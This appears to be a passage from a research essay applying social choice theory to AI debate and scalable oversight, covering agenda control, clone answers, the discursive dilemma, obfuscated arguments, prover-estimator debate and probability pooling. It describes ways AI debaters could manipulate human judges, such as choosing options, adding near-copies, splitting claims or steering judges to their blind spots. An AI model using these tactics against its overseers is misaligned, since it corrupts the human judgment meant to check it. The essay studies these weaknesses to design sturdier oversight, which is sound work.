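When judges vote honestly, the policy held back until last always wins, but judges who look ahead can prevent this. In the first row, Judge 1 sees that X would later lose to Z, and so votes for Y in the first round even though X is Judge 1's favourite. The person setting the order can still get any result by picking a different row.

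This power exists only when there is a cycle. If one answer would beat each of the others, honest judges will choose it whatever order the answers are compared in. Cycles are also impossible when the judges' views fit on a single line, as the median voter theorem requires. If three judges ranked three answers at random, a cycle would arise one time in 18. Cycles become more likely as the number of answers grows, and contested questions often have many.

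### How far can an agenda lead?

Policies usually differ in more than one respect. A rule for intensive-care beds, for example, could give any weight to age and to the chance of survival. Each such rule can be plotted as a point on a map, and each judge has a favourite point and prefers rules closer to it.

McKelvey (1976), in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control*, studied majority votes between points like these. According to the article *Intransitivities in Multidimensional Voting*, a series of majority votes can lead from any point to any other unless there is a point that no other point can beat. McKelvey (1979), in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, extended this to a much wider range of preferences, requiring only that they be continuous and that no two voters' preferences coincide locally.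 The votes can even lead to a point that every voter likes less than one they rejected earlier.

Suppose the three judges are given a fourth policy, W, which also serves patients in order of arrival but makes them fill in a slow paper form. Every judge ranks W just below Z. The panel first votes on Z against Y, and Y wins. Y then loses to X, and X loses to W, because Judges 2 and 3 would accept even the paper form to avoid priority by age. The panel ends up with W, although all three judges prefer Z, because Z was eliminated in the first vote.

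McKelvey's result has only rare exceptions, such as when voters' favourite points are arranged symmetrically around a centre. Shepsle (1979), in *Institutional Arrangements and Equilibrium in Multidimensional Voting Models*, therefore looked at rules that restrict what people can vote on, such as taking one dimension at a time. Under that rule, the panel would settle the weight given to age and then the weight given to survival, though splitting a question into parts creates other problems.

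A real chair has less power than the theorem suggests. Feld, Grofman and Miller show in *Limits on Agenda Control* that moving a vote towards the centre of opinion is much easier than moving it away, so plausible agendas will probably end near the centre. Reaching an extreme may take many votes and precise knowledge of everyone's preferences. A debate protocol with a few answers and one or two votes gives a chair little opportunity to do this.

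The last person to make a proposal can also have an advantage. *Democratic Policy Making with Real-Time Agenda Setting*, by Bernheim, Rangel and Rayo, models a group whose members take turns making proposals. The group votes on each proposal immediately, and any that passes replaces the current policy. For some kinds of policy, mainly those that divide benefits, the last proposer is in effect a dictator if enough people have had a chance to propose. By analogy, a debate that let both sides keep amending their answers could favour whichever side amended last.

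### The flying club

Michael Levine and Charles Plott describe the classic real case in *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978). They belonged to a flying club that was to meet once and decide by majority vote how many aircraft to own and of what kinds. Earlier discussions had cut the possibilities from hundreds of thousands to a few hundred, but members had strong and conflicting opinions about those that remained. Voting on several hundred fleets in pairs was impractical, so the club needed a sequence of questions to narrow them down. Levine and Plott had their own preferences and an opportunity to shape that sequence, and the club voted for the kind of fleet they wanted.

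One meeting is weak evidence, since nobody can know what the same members would have chosen under a different agenda. But an earlier version of the work, Levine and Plott (1975), also reports several series of experiments. Levine and Plott concluded that within some range of circumstances, a person can control a group's decision through the agenda alone. They said they did not know how wide that range was or exactly why the influence worked.

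People given the power to set the order of votes seem willing to use it. In *Agenda Control and Reciprocity in Sequential Voting Decisions*, Fischbacher and Schudy ran a laboratory experiment in which committees voted on a known series of yes-or-no proposals. Chairs who controlled the order arranged it to benefit themselves. The other members punished them only weakly, because chairs returned favours more often than ordinary members did.

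### Splitting the vote with a copy

Someone with no say over the order of votes may still be able to add an answer to the list. Suppose the answer with the most votes wins, and nine judges choose X over Y by five to four. Now someone adds X′, which is X with a slightly different age threshold. If three of X's supporters vote for X and two for X′, Y wins with four votes, even though no judge has changed their mind between X and Y.

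A majority design, which requires more than half the votes, would produce a deadlock instead of a win for Y, and the result would depend on the rule for deadlocks. If that rule keeps the existing policy, anyone who likes it has a reason to add copies of its strongest rival.

Other rules fail in the opposite direction. The Borda count ranks each answer by how often judges prefer it to a rival, averaged over all its rivals. Suppose each of ten judges shares a ranking with Judge 1, 2 or 3. Six rank the policies X, Y, Z, three rank them Y, Z, X, and one ranks them Z, X, Y. Someone then adds Z′, a near-copy of Z.

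| Answer | Share preferring it to X | Share preferring it to Y | Share preferring it to Z | Average | Average after adding Z′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | – | 70% | 60% | 65% | 63% |
| Y | 30% | – | 90% | 60% | 70% |
| Z | 40% | 10% | – | 25% | 33% |

X is the first choice of six of the ten judges and wins at first. Adding Z′ makes Y the winner, because Y beats Z by a much wider margin than X does, and that advantage now counts twice. A party that wants Y to win should therefore add weak answers like Z.

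### Rules that resist copies

The economist Nicolaus Tideman introduced independence of clones in 1987. A rule has this property if adding a copy of one answer never changes which of the original answers wins, counting a win for the copy as a win for the original. Several rules have this property, but each has a drawback.

| Rule | Effect of a near-copy | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Most votes wins | Splits the original's support | – |
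| Borda count | Can change the winner | – |
| Instant run-off: drop the least popular answer and transfer its votes, then repeat | None | Can eliminate a widely acceptable compromise |
| Schulze method: compare every pair and settle cycles by the strength of the majorities | None | Every judge must rank every answer |
| One judge drawn at random picks the winner | None | A minority's favourite sometimes wins |

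The instant run-off and the Schulze method give this protection only if each judge ranks the copies next to each other. In the example with nine judges, the instant run-off eliminates X′ and transfers its two votes to X, which wins five to four.

An instant run-off can eliminate an answer that would beat each of the others head to head. In another group of nine judges, four rank X first, Z second and Y last, and three rank Y first, Z second and X last. The other two rank Z first, but one prefers X to Y and the other prefers Y to X. Z would beat X by five to four and Y by six to three. The run-off eliminates Z in the first round, because only two judges rank it first, and X wins.

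The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies to all of these rules except the random judge, which relies on chance. Resisting copies and resisting dishonest votes are separate properties, so a designer has to check for both.

### Copies in training data

The same problem affects the way AI developers learn from human preferences. Irving and colleagues suggested training a model to predict the judges' verdicts, because people don't have time to judge every debate. That model would have to combine the views of judges who disagree. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) shows that, under ideal conditions, the usual training method ranks answers exactly as the Borda count does. If developers first replace each split vote with the majority's choice, as many do, the method instead ranks answers by how many rivals they beat.

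Language models routinely produce copies because they express the same answer in many slightly different ways. Halpern and colleagues point out that the number of versions in the data reflects how developers sampled and filtered the answers as much as what people want. In AI debate, the debaters write the answers, so a debater that often produced weak variants of a third answer could unintentionally shift the predictor's scores as Z′ did.

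Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, address this by weighting each answer according to how much of the space of possible answers lies closer to it than to any other answer in the data, so answers in a crowded region count for less. If Z and Z′ each counted half in the ten-judge example, X would again lead Y by 65% to 60%. Procaccia and colleagues prove that, with this weighting, small differences between copies make only small differences to the scores. They also tested the method on AI-written answers to a single prompt, with AI models as the judges. Adding near-copies changed the standard method's scores significantly more than theirs.

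Halpern and colleagues note that the designer no longer has to find duplicates but does have to specify when two answers count as similar. A debater could look for two wordings that the similarity measure places far apart but judges treat as the same policy. The proof also assumes that judges choose almost evenly between near-copies. That assumption fails when one copy has a small flaw that everyone notices, as W does.

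Another approach is to give each answer a probability instead of ranking the answers. A maximal lottery chooses the probabilities so that no other answer or mixture of answers would be preferred on average. If one answer beats all the others, it gets a probability of 1. In the three-judge cycle, each answer gets a third. Halpern and colleagues report that exact copies don't affect a maximal lottery but that near-copies can, however close they are.

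Their survey also describes a failure unrelated to copies. A real predictor scores every answer with one shared set of parameters, so fitting most comparisons well can mean getting a few badly wrong. It can even score one answer below another when every judge prefers the first.

### Wording, order and decoys

The examples so far assume that judges have fixed preferences and only the list changes, but the way a list presents the answers can also change what people prefer. In a 1981 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. The safer programme was chosen by 72% of people when they were told it would save 200, but by only 22% when they were told 400 would die. A debater defending a policy for hospital beds would gain a lot from being the one who describes it.

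A decoy is an extra answer that nobody is likely to choose but that makes a similar one look better. W might do this for Z, because Z is clearly better than W, while neither is as easy to compare with X. Marketing researchers first demonstrated the effect in the early 1980s with consumer products. In later experiments, it largely disappeared unless the descriptions gave the options' qualities as numbers. Decoys may therefore matter more when debaters compare survival rates than when they compare principles.

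The order in which answers appear also affects AI judges. *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems for multi-criteria decision-making* (2026) notes that earlier studies found this when AI models chose between two options. The researchers, who were asking a model to choose between ways of running an emergency department, included order in their statistical model and checked whether the statistical model predicted choices better than order alone. Showing each pair in both orders and counting only consistent verdicts removes most of the effect, but discards the close cases in which the order tipped the verdict.

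### Who writes the answers in a debate?

In most debate experiments, the researchers write the possible answers. Carro and colleagues gave each debater one of two opposing statements and did not allow it to concede. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) also supplied the two possible answers, and Rahman and colleagues reduced each contested claim about COVID-19 to true or false. This gives the organisers, rather than the debaters, full control of the agenda.

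Other protocols give some of that power to the debaters. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) describes open debate, in which one debater picks the answer it prefers and the other is assigned the opposing one. In Elasky and colleagues' protocol, one model writes an answer, a critic decides whether to agree with it, and the judge rules on that answer alone. This suits their coding and logic problems, where whether an answer is correct doesn't depend on the alternatives.

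On a contested question, the same format resembles a take-it-or-leave-it offer. Suppose the existing policy is Y, and the nine judges are those for whom Z is the compromise. A proposer offering X wins five to four, although five judges prefer Z to X. If the reward depends only on winning, the proposer has no strong reason to look for Z. If the reward is the proposer's share of the vote, offering Z gives a higher reward, because Z would beat Y by six to three.

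In the original design by Irving and colleagues, both debaters state their own answers. If the first debater in their holiday example names anything but the best destination, the second can name a better one and win, so the first has to start with the best. This argument needs a judge who can rank the options consistently, and a panel whose majority preferences form a cycle can't. The second debater can always name a policy that beats the first debater's two to one, so it would always win, and the results would give training no information about which policy is better.

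Making the debaters answer at the same moment removes this advantage. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) models debate this way, with the debaters choosing from a set of legal answers that the designer fixes. With the cyclic panel, the game is then rock, paper, scissors, and each debater does best by choosing each answer a third of the time, which matches the probabilities in the maximal lottery. Halpern and colleagues describe Nash learning from human feedback, a training method that aims to reach this kind of equilibrium by having a model compete against itself. Simultaneous answers would give debate a similar property, as long as the arguments don't change the judges' preferences much.

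Letting interested parties write the options showed no sign of harm in one deployed system. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public platform where AI agents deliberate on behalf of users. The agents write candidate statements and also rank them, and the Schulze method picks the winner. The paper compares this approach with nine other ways of producing a joint statement across ten deliberations, with two AI models as judges. The platform's own method produced the statements that agents were most likely to recognise as representing them, although Low, Duys and colleagues had expected agents to distort their statements to win. Every method that separated writing from ranking did worse. But nobody had trained these agents to win, and debaters rewarded for winning would have a stronger reason to distort what they write.

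The same comparison shows how much the person writing the instructions can affect the result. When a single AI model wrote the statement, asking it to be specific raised one judge's rating of the statement's practicality from 1.8 to 3.9 out of 5. The two judges disagreed about whether the specific version represented people better. One preferred it to the plain version in 26% of clear-cut comparisons and the other in 87%.

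### Choosing the pair

A designer might respond by reducing every question to two answers and taking a majority vote, which is strategy-proof. This moves agenda control to an earlier stage, where the judges can't see it. With the cyclic panel, X beats Y, Y beats Z, and Z beats X, each by an honest majority, so whoever chooses the pair determines the winner.

The choice of which options to debate can affect the outcome even without a cycle. If the nine judges who would accept Z as a compromise hear only a debate between X and Y, X wins. A yes-or-no question can hide the same choice. "Should younger patients get priority?" compares X with everything else, and each judge has to guess what "no" would mean in practice. Some might imagine a lottery and others arrival order, so the votes for "no" may not amount to support for any single policy.

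No published experiment appears to have tested whether AI debaters learn to exploit the choice of options on a contested question. The voting examples are arithmetic, and the flying club case shows that people can exploit that choice. Until someone tests this in AI debaters, a cautious design would guard against it.

1. The organisers invite answers from both debaters and from outsiders, and close the list before anyone knows who the judges are.
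2. Someone with no stake in the result merges near-copies and checks the wording with both sides.
3. Every answer meets every other in a separate debate, and the organisers publish all the results.
4. A rule announced in advance settles any cycle, for example by a lottery among the answers in it.

Publishing the result of every pairwise debate would reveal a cycle that a single debate can't show. But three answers need three debates and ten need 45, so the organisers will probably want a shortlist. The obvious way to get one is a preliminary poll. If the poll keeps the answers with the most first-choice votes, vote splitting returns, so the poll needs a copy-resistant rule as well.

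## What goes wrong when judges rule on parts of an argument?

Even when the two answers are fixed in advance, judges can rule either on the answers themselves or on subclaims, the smaller claims into which a debate breaks its main question. The same judges can reach opposite verdicts depending on which they rule on, so whoever writes the subclaims has a power much like agenda control over whole answers.

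### Why debates end in small claims

In the holiday example, the debaters narrowed their dispute to a passport, which the judge could check. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) applies the same idea to a large change to a computer program. One AI writes the code and the other disputes one function. They narrow the disagreement to which version of a software library is installed, a question a judge can settle without reading the rest of the code.

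*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes the simplest protocol of this kind. One AI writes out every step of its reasoning, the other points to a step it considers wrong, and the judge rules on that step alone. If the step is sound, the first AI wins the debate. The number of human rulings does not grow with the length of the reasoning. When the reasoning is too long to write out, the debaters can expand only the disputed step. If 100 steps each stand for 100 smaller ones, the first AI writes 200 lines instead of 10,000.

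### Majorities for both premises and against the conclusion

Suppose the case for X, priority for younger patients, rests on two premises, and a judge should accept X exactly when they accept both.

- P: younger patients gain more years of life from an intensive-care bed.
- Q: years of life gained matter more than equal treatment.

| Judge | P | Q | X |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| G | Yes | No | No |
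| H | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority's verdicts are inconsistent even though each judge's are consistent. X wins if the panel votes on the premises and draws the conclusion from the results (premise voting), but Y wins if it votes only on X (conclusion voting). With three premises, premise voting can accept a conclusion that every judge rejects. In *Aggregating sets of judgments*, List and Pettit (2002) imagine three workers deciding whether to give up a pay rise to fund a safety device. Each accepts a different two of the three premises, so every premise gets a majority, but all three workers reject the conclusion.

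According to *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory* (2014), versions of this problem appeared as early as 1922, but its modern study began with courts. Kornhauser and Sager (1986) studied appeal judges as a group that must reach one decision, and lawyers came to call the problem the doctrinal paradox. List and Pettit showed that it can affect any group that votes on connected questions and called it the discursive dilemma.

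The U.S. Supreme Court faced this problem in *Arizona v. Fulminante* (1991). A murder suspect had confessed in prison to an informant who offered him protection from other inmates. He was entitled to a new trial if the confession was coerced and its use at trial was not a "harmless error". The justices also disagreed about whether using a coerced confession could ever be harmless.

| Justices | Was it coerced? | Can such an error be harmless? | Was it harmless here? | New trial, on their own reasoning? |
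|---|---|---|---|---|
| White, Marshall, Blackmun, Stevens | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Scalia | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Kennedy | No | Yes | No | No |
| Rehnquist, O'Connor | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Souter | No | Yes | No view given | No |
| Majority | Yes, 5–4 | Yes, 5–4 | No, 5–3 | No, 5–4 |

The majority's answers to the three questions required a new trial, but only four justices favoured one on their own reasoning. Kennedy had rejected the majority's finding of coercion, but he accepted it and voted for a new trial, which settled the outcome.

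Nobody knows how common such conflicts are. *The Smoothed Likelihood of Doctrinal Paradox* (2021) calls their practical importance unclear and cites Christian List's conditions under which their likelihood tends to 0 or to 1 as panels grow. For example, if 60% of a judge pool accepts each premise and their opinions on the two are independent, only 36% accept both. Premise and conclusion voting then disagree on 12% of panels of three, 35% of panels of nine and 96% of panels of 101. If 75% accept each premise, 56% accept both, and the chance of a conflict tends to 0 as panels grow.

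### Which vote is more accurate?

Bovens and Rabinowicz (2006), in *Democratic answers to complex questions*, use Condorcet's jury theorem to compare premise voting with conclusion voting on questions that have a right answer. They find that premise voting is always better at reaching the right conclusion for the right reasons, though conclusion voting is sometimes better at reaching the right conclusion for any reason. The table applies their formulas to two unrelated premises, each as likely to be true as false.

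| Judges | Each judge is right about a premise | Right verdict, premise voting | Right verdict, conclusion voting | Right for the right reasons, premise voting | Right for the right reasons, conclusion voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60% | 71% | 73% | 42% | 30% |
| 3 | 80% | 90% | 89% | 80% | 70% |
| 101 | 60% | 98% | 75% | 96% | Under 1% |

The 75% in the last row is less impressive than it looks. A judge who is right about each premise 60% of the time accepts a true conclusion only 36% of the time, so a large panel almost always votes no. Voting no is correct three times in four because the conclusion is true only when both premises are.

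These figures support premise voting for large panels and factual questions. They depend on judges erring independently, but a debater can make judges' errors correlate by finding a subclaim that misleads most of them. The figures are also of little help with Q, which has no agreed answer.

### Why judges might misreport, and why no rule fixes everything

Premise voting gives judges an incentive to misreport. Judge G, who opposes X, can defeat it by voting against P despite believing it. Dietrich and List, in *Strategy-proof judgment aggregation* (2007), show that judges who mainly want the panel to endorse the right reasons gain nothing by misreporting, but those who care only about the result may. Conclusion voting removes this incentive but leaves the panel with no collective view on the reasons.

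Dietrich and List also prove that the two procedures can give the same verdict if every judge cares only about the result and votes accordingly. F would then accept both premises, G and H would reject both, and X would lose either way. The debater for X therefore gains from premise voting only if judges answer each part honestly. Designers might encourage honesty by showing each judge only one subclaim, but then nobody would vote on X and the conflict would go unnoticed. Debates in which people see only the smallest subclaims are designed this way.

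List and Pettit prove that no voting rule can avoid the dilemma while meeting a few natural conditions. The rule must work for any consistent set of individual views and treat all judges alike and all claims alike. Its results must be consistent, cover every question and include whatever follows from them.

The panel of F, G and H shows why. P, Q and "not X" each have two supporters, so a rule that treats judges and claims alike must accept all three or reject all three. Accepting all three is a contradiction, and so is rejecting all three, because rejecting "not X" means accepting X, which implies P.

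A panel can avoid this problem only by giving up one of the conditions, and most ways of doing so also give a debater something to target.

| What the panel gives up | How it then decides | What a debater can exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Handling every set of views | It relies on judges whose views line up from left to right | The median judge's view wins on every claim |
| Treating judges alike | One member decides when the votes conflict | That member |
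| Treating claims alike | Votes on the premises settle the conclusion | The choice of premises |
| Answering every question | It accepts a claim only with a large majority | The rule for deadlock |

With three connected claims, as here, List and Pettit's last option requires a claim to get more than two thirds of the votes to pass, so none of P, Q, X or their opposites would pass on this panel. Dietrich and List prove a counterpart of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem for connected questions like these. They show that if every claim can win or lose and the results must be complete and consistent, the only rule that nobody can manipulate lets one fixed judge decide everything.

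### What a debater gains from the breakdown

List and Pettit point out that nothing marks a claim as a premise. People who agree on how P, Q and X are connected can still disagree about which to settle first, and that choice determines the outcome of the hospital debate.

| Majority rulings the panel starts from | What follows | Who wins |
|---|---|---|
| P is true and Q is true | X is right | X |
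| P is true and X is wrong | Q is false | Y |
| Q is true and X is wrong | P is false | Y |

The last row is a bad argument because a moral judgment can't establish a medical fact. The middle row is ordinary moral reasoning: younger patients do gain more years, but giving them priority is unjust, so years of life can't matter more than equal treatment. The debater for Y could propose that order in good faith. A designer who lets one debater write the breakdown therefore gives that debater much of the control over the verdict.

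Debaters can also gain by choosing how finely to divide a claim. In the pool where 60% accept each premise, a panel of nine would accept X 19% of the time if it voted on X, but 54% of the time if the debater for X had it vote on P and Q. Dividing further can have the opposite effect. Suppose F accepts P only because younger patients are likelier to survive intensive care, G accepts it only because they live longer afterwards, and H accepts neither reason. The judges accept P by two to one but reject each reason by two to one, so the debater for Y would want a vote on the reasons. Bovens and Rabinowicz's *Democracy and Argument* gives an abstract example in which premise voting accepts a conclusion at one level of detail and rejects it at another.

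If the protocol leaves the voting method open, the debaters will argue about that too. Kornhauser and Sager (1993), in *The One and the Many*, suggest that a court facing the paradox hold a "metavote" on which method to use, after discussing questions like whether the outcome or the reasons matter more. That may work among judges who will meet again and care about consistency. On the hospital panel, G and H could see that conclusion voting defeats X and choose it for that reason. The debaters would also know which method to argue for. Designers should therefore fix the method before anyone sees the votes.

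Earlier rulings can also constrain later ones. List and Pettit describe a political party that votes to cut taxes in January and to raise defence spending in June, so by September it has largely settled whether to cut spending elsewhere. An AI debate system that stored accepted subclaims and reused them would have the same weakness. A debater could win approval for a principle in a debate where little depended on it, then rely on it in the hospital debate.

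As a simple safeguard, the panel could vote on both the premises and the conclusion, and the organisers could publish both results. If the results conflicted, the question would go back for more argument instead of either side winning the debate. This takes more of the judges' time, and it works only when they can form a sensible opinion of the whole answer. They probably can for the hospital question, but not for software too long to read.

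### Steering judges towards their mistakes

Breaking a question down also lets a debater look for the claims that judges get wrong. Imagine an honest case for X that splits into three subclaims, each of which splits into three more, and so on for four rounds, giving 81 small claims. All 81 are true, but judges wrongly reject 2% of such claims. If the claim put to the judges were picked at random, the honest side would lose 2% of debates. If the opponent picks it and knows which claims judges will wrongly reject, the opponent wins whenever the 81 include at least one of them, which is about 81% of the time.

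In May 2025 Geoffrey Irving, co-author of the original debate proposal, described this problem and a possible remedy. Asking the same question again cancels only random mistakes, so the protocol has to reach its verdict without depending on the questions that people reliably get wrong. Debate-by-jury tries to reduce these systematic mistakes, while Irving's remedy accepts that some will remain and assumes only that people are wrong on a small share of questions and that nobody knows which ones.

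The proposed rule deliberately favors Bob, the debater who tries to defeat a claim, over Alice, who tries to establish it. Bob may choose a set of questions, up to a fixed small share of the total, and replace the human answers with any answers he likes. If both debaters had unlimited computing power, Alice could win exactly when she had an argument that would survive errors on any set of questions of that size. An argument with ten necessary steps fails if Bob can overturn one, but an argument with several separate lines of support may survive because Bob would have to overturn answers in all of them.

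Bob can't list in advance every question in the chosen set, so Irving suggests freezing a copy of Bob at the start. The protocol asks this copy, starting fresh for each question, whether it would reject the human answer. Testing the copy on sample questions shows whether it rejects too many human answers. But Bob has to do much of the thinking before the debate begins.

### A small share of which questions?

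Irving's rule does not specify which set of questions the small share refers to. It could be the questions people ordinarily face. If judges are wrong about 1% of a million such questions, the 10,000 wrong answers could include everything anyone asks about intensive-care beds. Trained debaters might spend most of their time on those questions, so a low error rate on ordinary questions would not make the debate safe. Bob could also concentrate all the errors the rule allows on this one topic and defeat any case Alice made.

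The other candidate is the set of questions that trained debaters put to judges. Designers can observe these questions, but they don't know how often people answer them correctly. The questions might be unlike any that people have practice with, and they would probably change as training continued and debaters found new weak spots.

Choosing the size of the allowance is also hard. One reader asked how to measure the error rate when many questions have no source of true answers. Irving replied that teams of experts with more time could check a sample, or that designers could raise the allowance until useful work became impossible and then lower it slightly. The first suggestion works for factual subclaims like P, but not for Q, because experts might still disagree about it.

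The lopsided roles also cause a problem on contested questions. When Alice defends a claim about software, a failed defence can mean "don't trust this code yet", which is usually the cautious result. But if she defends X against a rival answer Y and fails, Y wins, even though it may be no better supported. Designers could run the debate twice, first with X as the claim to establish and then with Y. If both defences failed, the designers would learn that neither case could withstand the allowed number of errors, but they would still need a rule for deadlock.

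### Giving each subclaim a probability

A debater can also break a question down so that nobody can find the mistake. Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a large number that is the product of two secret primes. A quick test shows that the number has factors, but finding them is impractical. A dishonest debater can claim that it has none, divide the possible factors into ranges, and say that each range is empty. Both debaters know that one of these subclaims is false, but not which one. This is called the obfuscated arguments problem, and it arose without prompting in experiments with human debaters that Beth Barnes described in 2020.

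In prover-estimator debate, the prover argues for an answer, and its opponent, the estimator, only assigns each claim a probability of being true. The estimator therefore no longer has to find the false subclaim.

1. The prover gives an answer, and the estimator gives a probability that the claim is true.
2. The prover says whether that probability is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the claim into subclaims.
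3. The estimator gives a probability for each subclaim. The protocol works out what these imply for the larger claim and rewards the prover if the estimator's first figure was wrong in the direction the prover named.
4. The prover picks one subclaim, and steps 2 and 3 repeat.
5. In the last round a human rules on the remaining claim, and the ruling replaces the estimator's figures in the scoring.

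Suppose the estimator's last estimate for a claim was 30% and the prover called it too low. If the judge accepts the claim, the prover gains 0.7 of that round's stake. If the judge rejects it, the prover loses 0.3 of the stake. The estimator's score is always the opposite of the prover's. Stakes rise each round, so an estimator caught late loses more than it gained from earlier false estimates.

This takes away the advantage of hiding a mistake. If one subclaim in ten is false and nobody knows which, the estimator can give each a 10% chance of being false. Whichever one the prover picks is probably true, so the estimator is off by only about ten percentage points and the prover gains little. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator needs only somewhat more computing power than a dishonest prover to match it on average.

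An honest prover has a harder task because the proof requires the prover's argument to be stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims barely change the probability of the conclusion. Suppose a true conclusion needs 20 true subclaims. An estimator that puts each at 95% is nearly right about every one, but multiplying the estimates gives the conclusion only a 36% chance. By contrast, if the conclusion needs a majority of 21 independent pieces of evidence, lowering each from 80% to 75% reduces its probability only from 99.9% to 99.4%.

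Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore suggest making arguments stable by collecting many pieces of evidence for each claim and taking a majority vote. This works only if the pieces are independent. The protocol can't check that, so a person has to judge whether the pieces, and people's uncertainty about them, are correlated. If the judges share a blind spot about a topic, 21 pieces of evidence on that topic may all mislead them in the same way.

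The proofs also define the right answer through human judgment. The estimator does best by predicting what the judge will say, whether or not the judge is right. If judges reliably reject a true claim about survival rates, a good estimator will give it a low probability. The prover then can't gain from the judges' mistake, but the system still learns the wrong answer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave protocols that reduce systematic human error to future work. They have proved only that training should lead to correct answers in most cases, not that the judge will pick the right side in every debate.

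On a value claim such as Q, the estimator can only forecast the judge's opinion, but a probability is still more informative than a yes or no. Suppose the estimator expects two in three judges to accept P and two in three to accept Q. If it treats the two as independent, it gives X a 44% chance, whereas premise voting on the panel of F, G and H would accept X outright. But a 67% chance that a judge accepts Q shows how opinion divides, not how likely Q is to be true. A debater who can change which judge rules in the last round can also change the probability the estimator should give.

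## Can judges' probabilities be combined so that extreme reports do little harm?

In prover-estimator debate, an AI system forecasts how a judge will rule. Organisers could instead ask every judge on a panel for a probability and combine the reports into one number. The harm an extreme report can do depends on the formula, since a single report can decide the result under some formulas and has almost no effect under others.

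Probabilities carry information that votes lose. If three judges lean slightly towards X and two are almost certain of Y, a majority vote picks X, and the count doesn't show how weakly the three judges favor it. Probabilities also give a finer training signal. A debater gets credit for moving a judge from 20% to 40%, even though the judge's vote would stay the same.

### What a probability means without an answer key

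A probability has its usual meaning for a factual subclaim such as P, that younger patients gain more years of life from an intensive-care bed. About seven in ten of the claims that a good judge rates at 0.7 should turn out to be true.

For the hospital question as a whole, "0.7 for X" could mean that the judge has a 70% chance of still choosing X after long reflection, that the judge expects 70% of the pool to choose X, or that the judge supports X fairly strongly. Judge E, for example, might firmly oppose X and still expect most of the pool to choose it. Organisers have to tell judges which meaning to use, or the formula will combine unlike quantities. They can check only the forecast of the pool's opinion, by polling the pool, but paying judges for accurate forecasts would reward them for guessing what others think, as Kleros does.

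Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, distinguish between wanting a group probability that reflects the evidence well and wanting one that represents the members' opinions fairly. They argue that averaging serves fairness but not accuracy. On a claim like Q, that years of life matter more than equal treatment, a panel can mostly aim only for fairness, which is a reason to average. However, a single judge can move the average a long way by reporting an extreme probability.

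### Four formulas and one hostile judge

Suppose five judges report probabilities of 0.55, 0.60, 0.60, 0.65 and 0.70 for X, and X wins if the combined figure is above 0.5. Organisers could combine the reports in four common ways.

- The average, or linear pool, adds up the reports and divides by five.
- The logarithmic pool multiplies the reports together and takes the fifth root, does the same with the five probabilities against X, and rescales the two results so that they add up to 1. This is the same as averaging the reports' log-odds.
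- The trimmed mean drops equal numbers of the lowest and highest reports and averages the rest. Here it drops one from each end.
- The median is the middle report.

The table shows what happens when hostile judges replace the highest reports with 0.

| Reports of 0 | Average | Logarithmic pool | Trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| One | 0.48 | 0 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
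| Two | 0.35 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.55 |
| Three | 0.23 | 0 | 0.18 | 0 |

One hostile judge who reports 0 reverses the verdict under the average. Under the logarithmic pool, that judge dictates the verdict, because the pool multiplies the judges' probabilities and a product that includes a zero is zero. If another judge reports 1, the logarithmic pool has no value, so Dietrich and List define it only for judges who give every possible outcome a probability above zero. Banning exact zeros gives limited protection, since a report of 0.01 still pulls the pool down to 0.36, and a report of 0.05 pulls it to 0.43.

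An advantage of the logarithmic pool, though, is that it gives the same result whether evidence arrives before or after the reports are combined. Suppose two judges put P at 0.2 and 0.8, and then a study appears whose result is four times as likely if P is true. If the judges update on the study before the organisers average their reports, the result is 0.72. If the organisers average first and then update on the study, it is 0.80. The logarithmic pool gives 0.80 either way. Dietrich and List warn that under other formulas, someone could manipulate the group by choosing when to disclose a fact.

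The average resists a different kind of manipulation, adding unrelated options to the list, because the panel's probability for an answer depends only on the probabilities judges give that answer. With more than two possibilities, weighted and unweighted averages are the only formulas that have this property and also adopt any opinion all the judges share. But adding a near-copy of X can still lower X's average, because each judge will probably divide X's probability between the two.

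### The breakdown point

Statisticians measure resistance to bad data by the breakdown point, the smallest share of the data that someone would have to replace to push the result as far as they liked. *Non-asymptotic analysis and inference for an outlyingness induced winsorized mean* credits the finite-sample version to Donoho and Huber in 1983 and notes that no reasonable estimator of a typical value has a higher breakdown point than the median. Changing a single value can move an average any distance, while doing the same to a median requires changing about half the data.

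Probabilities can't go below 0 or above 1, so one false report can move the average of five reports by at most 0.2. A more useful measure is how many false reports it takes to push the result outside the range of the honest ones. In a panel of five, it takes one for the average and the logarithmic pool, two for the trimmed mean above, and three for the median.

Even when the median stays within the range of honest reports, a few hostile judges can still change the verdict. The median is above 0.5 exactly when most judges report more than 0.5, so it always gives the same verdict as a majority vote and is just as easy to change when the honest judges are evenly divided.

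The median resists extreme reports better than the average does if the reward depends on the combined probability and not on who wins. Suppose honest reports are spread evenly between 0.3 and 0.7. On a panel of 101, ten hostile reports of 1 then raise the median by about 0.02 and the average by about 0.05. But if half the honest judges report 0.1 and half report 0.9, one hostile judge can move the median from 0.1 to 0.9. The median is stable only when honest reports cluster near the middle, which they may not do on a contested question.

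### Why a median rewards honesty

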